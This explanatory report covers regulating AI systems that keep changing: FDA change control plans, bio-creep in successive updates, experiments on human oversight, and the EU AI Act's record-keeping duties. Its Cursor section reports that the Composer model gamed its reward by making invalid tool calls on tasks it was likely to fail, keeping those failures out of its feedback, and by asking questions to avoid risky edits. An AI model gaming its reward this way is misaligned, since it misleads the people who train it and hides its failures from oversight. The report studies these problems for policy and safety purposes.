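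## How do medical-device regulators approve future changes in advance?

Medical-device regulators approve future changes by reviewing a written plan for them together with the device. The provider lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks. If the regulator accepts the plan, the provider can make those changes without seeking approval again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed version, the predetermined change control plan. About one in twenty recently authorised AI devices has such a plan, and most devices still change only when their provider releases an update.

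### From one-off approval to a plan

US regulators evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Significant changes generally need a new submission. This approach suits an X-ray machine better than software that a company could retrain every month. The FDA therefore proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022.

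The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains the detailed recommendations. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

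The guidance isn't binding, but a provider must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it as part of the device. A provider that departs from the plan will generally be selling what US law calls an adulterated and misbranded device, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

### What goes into a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive-care software sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level suggest that the patient is becoming unstable. The provider wants to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms.

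The plan starts with a *description of modifications*. The FDA recommends limiting this to a few specific changes that the provider can test. For each change, the provider states the expected performance, how often it plans to update the device, and whether people or software will carry out the update. It also states whether every device will get the same version or each hospital's copy will adapt separately.

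Next comes the *modification protocol*, which has four parts:

1. **Data.** The provider explains how it will collect new patient data, how it will establish the correct answer for each case, and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
2. **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
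3. **Performance evaluation.** It sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The alarm software must raise significantly fewer false alarms, while its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.
4. **Update procedure.** It explains how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

If an update fails its evaluation and the provider can't resolve the failure, the provider must record the result and not release the update. The provider can repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is sensible when a data file was corrupt, but allowing it also gives providers a reason to look for such causes.

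The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect, because updates that are harmless separately can cause problems together.

A plan can cover software that updates itself, but the FDA describes automatic updates as more complex. It suggests that providers set limits on how far these updates can go, and advises companies to discuss them with the agency before applying.

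### What still needs a new submission

A provider needs to make a new submission to the FDA for a significant change that the plan doesn't include. In the intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the provider wants to advertise this. The plan covered only reducing false alarms and had no method for testing predictions, so the provider needs a new submission even though the software has improved.

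A provider also needs a new submission if it makes a change listed in the plan but tests it differently than the plan describes. Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows retraining for a particular group of patients, but the provider can't establish the correct answers by the method in the plan, so it uses another.

A plan for future changes can't include a change to the device's intended use, and the FDA expects that most changes to the medical conditions or patients the device is for won't qualify either. For example, an update under the plan can't turn a skin-lesion tool for doctors into one for patients. Changes to the plan itself usually need approval too, which stops a provider from lowering the pass marks when an update fails.

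### What users learn about an update

The FDA recommends that companies use a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, to tell users that the device has an authorised plan for future changes and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, the data behind the change and how well the device now performs. It should cover only changes already made to the user's version, including any specific to one hospital. Public summaries should outline the planned changes and tests, although companies can leave out trade secrets.

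The guidance presents some of the most useful information only as questions for providers to consider: whether a hospital can decline an update, whether anyone will tell a past patient if the new version would give them a meaningfully different result, and whether the hospital can return to the previous version. A plan that doesn't allow a return leaves the hospital with few options if an update goes wrong.

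### How many devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74% of the plans included a way to notify users and 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for.

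Most of the plans with a notification method changed the labelling or instructions. A third used messages in the device's interface, and 30% used direct correspondence. Doctors who already know how to use a device may not reread its instructions, so a message on the screen would probably reach them better.

Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and concluded that there were barriers nobody had yet identified. One may be that a company has to know what it wants to change before it sells the device.

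The FDA's guidance lists three main types of change that a plan may cover. A provider can improve performance by retraining on the same kind of data, make the device work with new inputs such as another make of scanner, or adapt it to a particular group of the patients it already serves.

It also doesn't show whether any of these devices learns by itself. The best evidence is from *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, which reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. Among the more than 1,500 machine-learning devices the FDA had authorised by June 2026, any that retrain themselves on data from their own patients must therefore be rare, if they exist at all. So nearly all the practical experience with plans comes from updates that people chose, tested and released.

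### A real update to a lung-disease tool

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. Under its plan, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, a net gain of three patients. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the tool rules out, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

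However, the plan only required the new version to meet the original device's targets and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure, not to improve on it. The new version passed easily. Several of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA, but the study's design makes the result fairly easy to trust. The company set the margin in advance, none of the 300 patients was in the training data, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of them to help establish the correct diagnosis.

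The margin is still generous. If a tool that finds 41% of cases lost 10 points, it would miss about a quarter of the patients it used to catch. Fibresolve also didn't learn this update from use, because the company trained the new model on the same group of patients as the first version.

### Twenty small losses

A margin becomes more dangerous when a provider applies it to each successive update. If software detects 90% of strokes and a rule lets each update be up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the version before it, the first update could detect 89.5%, the second 89% and the twentieth 80%. Every update would have followed the rule, but among 1,000 stroke patients the software would now miss 200 instead of 100.

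If the original accuracy is *a* and each update may reduce it by up to *d*, accuracy after *n* updates can fall to *a* − *nd*. If the provider instead compares every update with the original version, accuracy can't fall below *a* − *d*, however many updates there are. With the same half-point margin, the twentieth version would still have to detect at least 89.5% of strokes.

The loss at each step is also hard to detect. At 90% accuracy, a test on 1,000 stroke patients has a standard error of about one percentage point, twice the size of that loss. This imprecision also limits how reliably the cap in the second rule can be enforced.

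Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when they show that each new drug is not much worse than the previous one, which was itself slightly worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for AI devices. An update could pass if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other by at most 5 points.

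In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that worsened alternated from one update to the next. A well-meaning company might make such a trade-off, for example to simplify its product. In another simulation, the proposals first improved steadily and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows average final sensitivity over 50 runs of each simulation.

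| Approval rule | Gradually worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version led to a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, because a device that had improved a lot could become much worse and still outperform the original. The rule in the last row, which also used stricter statistical tests, did well in both.

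When every proposal was a large improvement, that rule delayed approval, and average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for approving everything at once.

It also failed when conditions changed so much that the better of two versions in one period became the worse one in the next. In that case, its final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a device that never changed. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that this kind of protection holds only if the data keep the same distribution throughout. This limits its usefulness, because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to let a device learn.

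These are simulations, and Feng and colleagues designed the first one to produce bio-creep. They show that sensible-looking rules can allow bio-creep, but not how often it happens in hospitals. A lack of reported cases wouldn't be very reassuring, because according to *AEGIS*, gradual deterioration isn't a reportable event and so doesn't show up in the FDA's database of device problems.

### Does the FDA's approach prevent bio-creep?

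The FDA recommends testing each new version of a device against both the original version and the most recent modified one. The first comparison limits the total loss of performance across updates, and the second limits the loss from any single update.

Small losses can still add up and erase earlier gains. If the stroke software had improved from 90% to 95%, eleven updates that each lost half a point would bring it down to 89.5%, and each update could pass both comparisons. A provider could avoid this by also comparing each update with the best version so far, which would add little to the tests it already has to run.

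Many US devices reach the market because their provider shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must match the version from before any changes under that plan. This stops one company's gradual losses in performance from lowering the standard for its competitors. Once the FDA has cleared the changed device in a later submission, that version can also serve as the comparison. When it reviews that submission, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to review the earlier updates again.

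Feng and colleagues doubted that an automatic procedure could control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The FDA's plans have no such time limit, so a company that never needs a new submission could go a long time without a full review.

### The EU and other regulators

The EU has a similar exemption but gives much less detail about how to use it. Its main text on the subject is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act fits with EU device law. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, and the EU's AI Board issued it jointly in June 2025.

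RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that under the joint guidance, pre-determined changes that are exempt under the AI Act shouldn't count as changes to the certified device under device law either. Otherwise, an update could pass under one law and still require a new assessment under the other, and the exemption would be of little use to a company making medical AI.

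Companies still don't know how precise the advance description has to be, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in device law. The paper treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model. A company could reasonably use the plan's three parts to organise its EU documents, but it would still have to persuade its notified body that the content was sufficient. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, so companies have had little chance to see what notified bodies will accept.

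*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add change control plans to EU device law. At present, the cost of new assessments often leads companies to sell a version of their AI that doesn't change. The reform would help with changes a company can foresee, but the paper warns that companies with innovative devices often can't foresee theirs.

The FDA also published joint principles with the Canadian and British regulators in 2023. They call for planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable, which gives companies that sell in several countries a common starting point. However, the principles are not binding, and approval in one country doesn't carry over to another.

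### Would this work for hiring or credit?

Much of this planning would also work outside medicine. The provider of a hiring tool could list the changes it expects, set the pass marks before retraining, compare each version with the original, tell employers what had changed and keep the ability to restore an earlier version. The FDA's question about the combined effect of all planned changes would also be worth asking of any company that retrains its product every week.

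The tests are the hard part, because they need a correct answer to compare the tool's output with. Fibresolve's developers had surgical tissue to check against for nearly all their patients, but nobody can find out how well a rejected job applicant would have done the job.

In medicine, too, it can be hard to find out whether a tool was right. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose results researchers compare with doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. Some patients never get a clear diagnosis, doctors may disagree, and the test result can change what doctors and patients do next. Similarly, a lender using a credit tool finds out whether people repay only months or years later, and only for the people it lent to. If the tool retrains every week and the loans run for two years, it will have changed about 104 times before the lender has complete results for the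 first week's loans.

A hiring company could get recruiters' decisions much sooner, but they are a poor substitute. The FDA asks providers whether errors in their reference answers are independent of the device's errors. The errors clearly aren't independent when a tool learns from recruiters, and a tool that has picked up recruiters' prejudices will score very well when the company checks it against those same recruiters.

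Some tests don't need a correct answer. For example, a test can measure how far each version's ranking of the same CVs has moved from the original version's ranking. This would catch a series of small changes in the same direction, the twenty-update problem, which affects CV-ranking tools as well as stroke-detection tools. It would not show whether the tool is good at choosing people, because a tool can be consistent and still choose badly.

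A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. This costs money, and the loans would have to be small enough not to harm people who couldn't afford them. An employer can interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants fairly cheaply, but few employers would hire people at random to test their software.

Changing conditions are another difficulty. In a recession, for example, the version of a credit tool that used to be better at predicting who will repay may become the worse one. Even the strictest rule in the simulations failed in this situation.

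For hiring and credit tools, a sensible plan would limit how far weekly updates can move the results from those of the last version with known outcomes. The limit would also hold back some real improvements, but the provider can't tell those improvements from mistakes until the outcomes are known. The full expert review every couple of years would suit these tools well, because many of the outcomes would be known by then. Someone would also have to read the plan before release. The FDA does this for medical devices, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own plan.

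## Can people oversee a system whose behaviour changes?

People can oversee a changing system to some extent, but checking its outputs one at a time is unreliable. In experiments, people follow wrong advice, reject good advice and fail to notice that a system has changed. They judge updates better when someone shows them where the old and new versions differ most. Most rules on human oversight focus on individual decisions and stopping the system, and give the people who use it little say over updates.

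### Decisions, updates and continued operation

The hiring tool retrains every week on recruiters' decisions. A recruiter who disagrees with one of its scores is overseeing a single decision. She needs time to read the CV, the authority to overrule the score and a rough idea of where the tool tends to go wrong.

For a CV-screening system that updates weekly, overseeing an update means deciding whether the new version should replace the current one. Reviewing one CV is little help with that decision, so the person making it needs both versions' results for many applicants, and a pass mark that nobody can change after seeing the results.

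Someone also has to decide whether to keep the tool running, pause it, restore an earlier version or shut it down. That person needs months of figures, a stored version to go back to, another way to hire people in the meantime, and enough seniority to interrupt the company's recruitment.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly gives overseers powers over individual outputs, plus the ability to stop the system. Colorado's right to human review also concerns one person's case. Neither law gives a recruiter or an employer the power to approve an update, so updates depend on the provider's own tests and plans. Even the FDA only asks device makers to consider whether hospitals can decline an update. A recruiter could therefore correct every bad score she notices and still have a worse tool after the next update.

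### Do overseers catch errors?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight of AI-supported decisions with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Beforehand, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to simulate a job, and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

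Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

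Despite the warning and the explanations, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women. Those using the fair AI did not, and those using the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

These people often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides didn't cancel out its discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow a machine's advice), not automation bias.

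People in the experiment earned money for picking good performers, not for being fair, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Real employers also reward results, and participants in follow-up interviews put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Recruiters might still behave differently if their employer put fairness first. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

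The result is more worrying for a tool that learns from its overseers, because each discriminatory score that recruiters accept can feed back into its training.

Other recent experiments did find automation bias, at fairly low rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, puts it at about 7%, counting errors that people were unlikely to make without the AI. AI help improved their performance overall. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. It did seem to make the resulting errors more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and reports rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

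The 7% leaves out some of the errors that overseers miss, so it doesn't show that they catch more than 90% of a system's errors. It excludes errors that an overseer failed to catch but would also have made alone. The West Point experiment also covered only cases in which people followed incorrect information, not those in which they missed something because the system hadn't pointed it out. With a hiring tool, many of the serious errors are of the second kind, because recruiters never open the CVs at the bottom of the ranking.

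The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

### A better system can make a worse team

People who work with a system for long enough learn which of its answers to check. An update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she doesn't know she should start checking its predictions for them.

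In a test of the effect, online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Someone who always accepted would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, so workers could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

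After 75 objects, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. One group got a compatible update, after which the AI's errors all fit the old pattern. For example, it might now fail only on *small* blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, after which the AI began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one left teams worse off than those whose AI had never improved, because workers had to learn the error pattern again.

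Performance settled again afterwards. But Bansal and colleagues tested only one update, and a tool that retrains every week could change again before recruiters had learned its previous weaknesses.

They also propose a way to measure the problem. If *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one, the compatibility score is

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases *h*₁ gets right).

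A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Retraining simple models on 5,000 examples instead of 200 produced average scores from 0.40 to 0.76 across predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, even though every model improved by the standard measure. Most weekly updates would bring a much smaller increase in data, so these results show that the problem can be severe, but not how severe it usually is.

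An average can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose the doctor's software makes predictions for 1,000 patients. The old version gets 950 right and the new one 980. Even if all 20 of the new version's errors are on patients the old version got right, the score is still high, at 930 ÷ 950, or about 0.98. But all 20 could be elderly patients whose results the doctor no longer checks. A provider should therefore also calculate the score for the groups of cases that users have learned to trust.

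Providers can reduce the problem in training. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on cases the previous version got right, and a developer can choose the penalty's weight. In their tests, making the new version somewhat more compatible with the old one reduced accuracy only a little, but high compatibility could reduce it a lot.

### Would anyone notice the change?

An overseer who knows that a system has changed can at least check it more carefully. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice such changes. Each of their 252 participants used facial recognition to try to identify people in American Civil War photographs over eight rounds. Behind the scenes, the researchers randomly assigned each round either a model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021.

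After each round, participants compared the model with the one in the previous round. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised a real change in 57% of cases, but when nothing had changed, they thought it had in 62%. Yet the differences were large. The older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one 20, and the comparison screen showed the number of results for both rounds.

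The better model also helped participants less than its test results suggested. Its recall, the share of true matches it found, was 76%, compared with 54% for the old model. But participants identified 63% of the true matches in its results, up from 56% with the old model, and were no less likely to pick a wrong face.

But participants rated the newer model as more accurate, giving it an average of 34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing which model they were using. So a provider may be able to detect a change by averaging many users' ratings, even if few individual users could report it. This supports collecting feedback centrally rather than relying on each recruiter to notice changes.

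Telling people about an update isn't enough either. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round of corrections, most participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers told them that updates could make the agent worse.

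When an update made the agent worse overall, people who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected made the right choice only 42.0% of the time. That board often showed the improvement they had asked for but not the damage elsewhere. People who saw the board on which the two versions' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time.

The game was simple, the participants weren't experts, and the researchers could pick the most revealing board because they knew the correct score for each one. The provider of a hiring tool has no correct scores for CVs, but it could still show reviewers the 50 CVs whose ranking changed most since the last version. Reviewers would probably learn more from these than from 50 random ones.

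Explanations may not alert people to a change. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) found that when an update changed the AI's explanations, people followed its recommendations about as often as before, although the change could affect their stated trust in it.

Trust takes time to return after someone fixes the system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After the AI had been confidently wrong a few times, they bet less, and the human-AI team earned less as a result. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones began to recover only after about 25 further examples. Recruiters may therefore keep ignoring good advice for a while after their employer restores an earlier version of its hiring tool.

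### How Cursor oversees a new version every five hours

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a useful real case because its developers describe both the update process and some of what went wrong. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle works like this:

1. Programmers use the current version, and software records how they respond.
2. Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from these interactions into rewards, which are scores for the model's behaviour.
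3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant losses in performance.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The programmers oversee code, not the model. A programmer who rejects a bad edit protects her own project and incidentally supplies a training signal. She doesn't decide whether to release the next version of the model, and may not know there is one. Recording, scoring, training and testing are largely automated. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether a person approves each release.

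Staff make their most important decisions when they design the reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the reward for an earlier Cursor model that suggests what a programmer might type next. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Staff chose that threshold once, and it shaped how the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, far more than any team could review.

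The effects of a badly designed reward spread just as widely. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Staff corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, so a reviewer looking at one conversation might well have approved. But staff monitoring the overall figures noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling sharply, and they changed the reward.

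Nannini and colleagues, writing about agents under EU law, raise the risk that reinforcement learning can teach a system to evade oversight. The broken calls are a mild example. Composer learned behaviour that kept its failures out of the feedback, though it didn't hide anything from a supervisor.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits of this sort are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when they don't get what they want, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for faults that programmers notice, but much less convincing for a security flaw that nobody discovers for six months, because the programmer who accepted the code will have given it a good score.

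Staff also watch for odd behaviour before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began to leave long reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal tool. Staff sometimes add new rewards to discourage such habits. They also keep replacing the tasks in CursorBench, which come from the work of Cursor's engineers, so that the tests resemble what programmers currently ask for.

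The company's account shows that people can find and correct some faults in a model that changes several times a day, but not how many they missed. They were also the model's developers, with access to the training data, the reward and the figures for all users. An employer that buys a hiring tool normally has none of this access.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse, a more serious objection than legal scholars' usual complaint that organisations do too little of it. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

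His argument starts from evidence that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and many were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

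If human oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance. An agency can buy a tool that it wouldn't trust to run alone, assign an official to oversee it and call the arrangement safe. Requiring oversight also shifts blame to the overseers. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

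Continual learning would make it even easier to shift blame this way. The provider of a hiring tool could argue that recruiters failed to catch the tool's discriminatory scores and that their decisions had taught it to discriminate.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which agencies must justify using an algorithm at all, give evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start. For a system that keeps learning, agencies would have to renew both the evidence and the approval.

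### Test the overseers, support them or move them?

One reply is to keep human oversight but make organisations prove that it works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argues that nobody should rely on oversight that has been tested and found not to work. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites cases in which people did correct machines, including British child welfare experts who overruled bad advice and drivers who took over from autonomous cars. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Because results depend so much on the task, there is good reason to test overseers on the tool they will oversee. Green would probably agree, since he asks for the same evidence.

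Another reply is that overseers often fail because they lack time, training or power, and employers can fix that. The AI Act already requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Small changes to the work may also help. Green himself cites evidence that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the labelling experiment suggests that correcting a score should take no more effort than accepting it.

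However, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could choose whichever applicant they liked, and this did not prevent discrimination. Green adds that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also sees a deeper difficulty in that organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This objection is strong when the staff and the algorithm are predicting the same thing, but weaker when the staff know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that an applicant's two-year gap in employment was for cancer treatment.

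The best reply for changing systems is to move more of the control to the update stage. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so most of his evidence doesn't apply directly to someone deciding whether to release a new version. That person can compare thousands of results, spend hours on the decision and stop a fault before it affects anyone.

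People who review updates can also end up approving them without proper checks. Solomon and colleagues found that people often assume an update has helped. Nobody could study a new version carefully every five hours, so at that pace software has to check each version, while people set the tests, investigate unusual results and decide when to stop. Stored memory is even harder to oversee, because it can change a chatbot without any release to review. The provider would have to test samples of users' copies regularly, or limit what the stored memory can affect.

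The recruiter would still be needed if control moved elsewhere. *Better Together*, a legal article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as correcting bias. A rejected applicant may reasonably want to talk to someone who can take responsibility for the decision, even if that person isn't good at spotting the tool's errors. But an employer shouldn't present that conversation as evidence that its oversight catches errors.

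### What would prove that oversight works?

The most direct way to prove that oversight works is to plant errors and count how many the overseers find. The employer could mix fictitious CVs with real ones and give some of them clearly wrong scores, such as a low score for an applicant who meets every requirement. It should also count how often recruiters overrule correct scores, because someone who overrules every score would find every planted error.

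Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of recruiters' detection rate. If they find 8 out of 10, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to well over 90%. If they find 80 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 71–87%. Some of the errors should be among low-ranked CVs that recruiters don't normally open, since finding those is also part of their job. The employer would also need new examples after significant updates, because recruiters who reliably catch the system's earlier mistakes may miss new ones.

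The override rate doesn't show whether human intervention improves decisions, although software can record it automatically. Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two recruiters each override 50, a rate of 5%. One corrects 45 of the errors and wrongly overrules 5 good recommendations, which leaves 10 bad decisions. The other corrects 5 errors and overrules 45 good recommendations, which leaves 90 bad decisions, compared with 50 if nobody had intervened.

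The override rate is even harder to interpret when the tool learns from the people who oversee it. If overrides fall from 10% to 2% over a year, the tool may have improved, the recruiters may have stopped checking, or the tool may have learned to reproduce the recruiters' prejudices, in which case they would see nothing to correct.

An employer should therefore compare the final decisions with what the tool would have decided alone and what recruiters would have decided without it. If the combination is no better than the tool alone, the recruiters aren't improving its decisions, however often they override it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's workshops also wanted organisations to assess real outcomes, not just whether staff had followed the rules. Good outcome data are scarce in hiring, so employers may have to rely mainly on the planted errors.

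Similar tests would work for updates. The provider could mix deliberately damaged versions with genuine ones. It could then record how many damaged versions its reviewers and automatic tests stop, how many good versions they hold back and how long a gradual decline goes unnoticed. To test control over continued operation, it could time how long staff take in an unannounced drill to pause the tool, restore the last good version and confirm that every customer has it.

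## What records can show how a changing system behaved?

An investigator can reconstruct an old decision by a changing system only if someone saved the input, the output, the version that produced it and whatever that version had in memory. The EU's AI Act makes providers keep documents about a high-risk system for ten years, but it lets companies delete the system's logs after six months. Saving everything needed to reconstruct a decision is technically possible and often cheap. The harder problem is that records detailed enough to replay a decision also contain personal data, which companies are not allowed to keep for longer than they need.

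### One rejection, eight months later

Suppose a provider first sells its hiring tool in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties start to apply to it. In April the tool gives a woman's CV 41 points out of 100. The logistics company's recruiters read only CVs that score above 60, so the company rejects her. In December she hears that other people with gaps in their employment also got low scores, and she complains to the national authority. By then the tool has retrained about 35 times.

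The authority's investigator could run her CV through the current version, but that would only show how the tool would treat her now. To find out what happened in April, the investigator needs:

- the CV as the tool received it, after any conversion into a standard form;
- the score, and any reasons the tool displayed with it;
- the exact version of the weights;
- any notes the tool had stored, or documents it looked up;
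- the settings, such as how much work experience counted;
- the recruiters' decisions on which that version had last trained;
- the tests it passed before release, with the results;
- the name of whoever approved it, or the rule that released it automatically;
- what the recruiters did with the score, including whether anyone opened the CV.

The settings and the training data help to establish who was responsible. If the company had set the tool to reward continuous employment, the low score resulted largely from the company's own choice. If the tool had learned to do this from recruiters' earlier decisions, the provider should have caught it in testing.

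### What the AI Act makes companies keep

Three of the Act's duties cover most of this list. Article 11 requires technical documentation that describes the system and shows how it complies. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data, modifications and record-keeping. The table compares the investigator's list with the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduced.

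| What the investigator needs | Closest duty | Minimum time kept |
|---|---|---|
| CV and score | Logs, if the provider treats each scoring as an event to log | 6 months |
| Exact version | Documentation identifies versions; only a log can link one to a particular score | 10 years; 6 months |
| Stored notes and retrieved documents | No express duty; logs may include them | 6 months, if logged |
| Settings | Documentation describes the options; logs may show the values in use | 10 years; 6 months |
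| Data behind the last update | Procedures for managing data | 10 years for the procedures; no period for the data |
| Tests | Test procedures and reports | 10 years |
| Approval | Procedures for modifications; list of staff responsibilities | 10 years |
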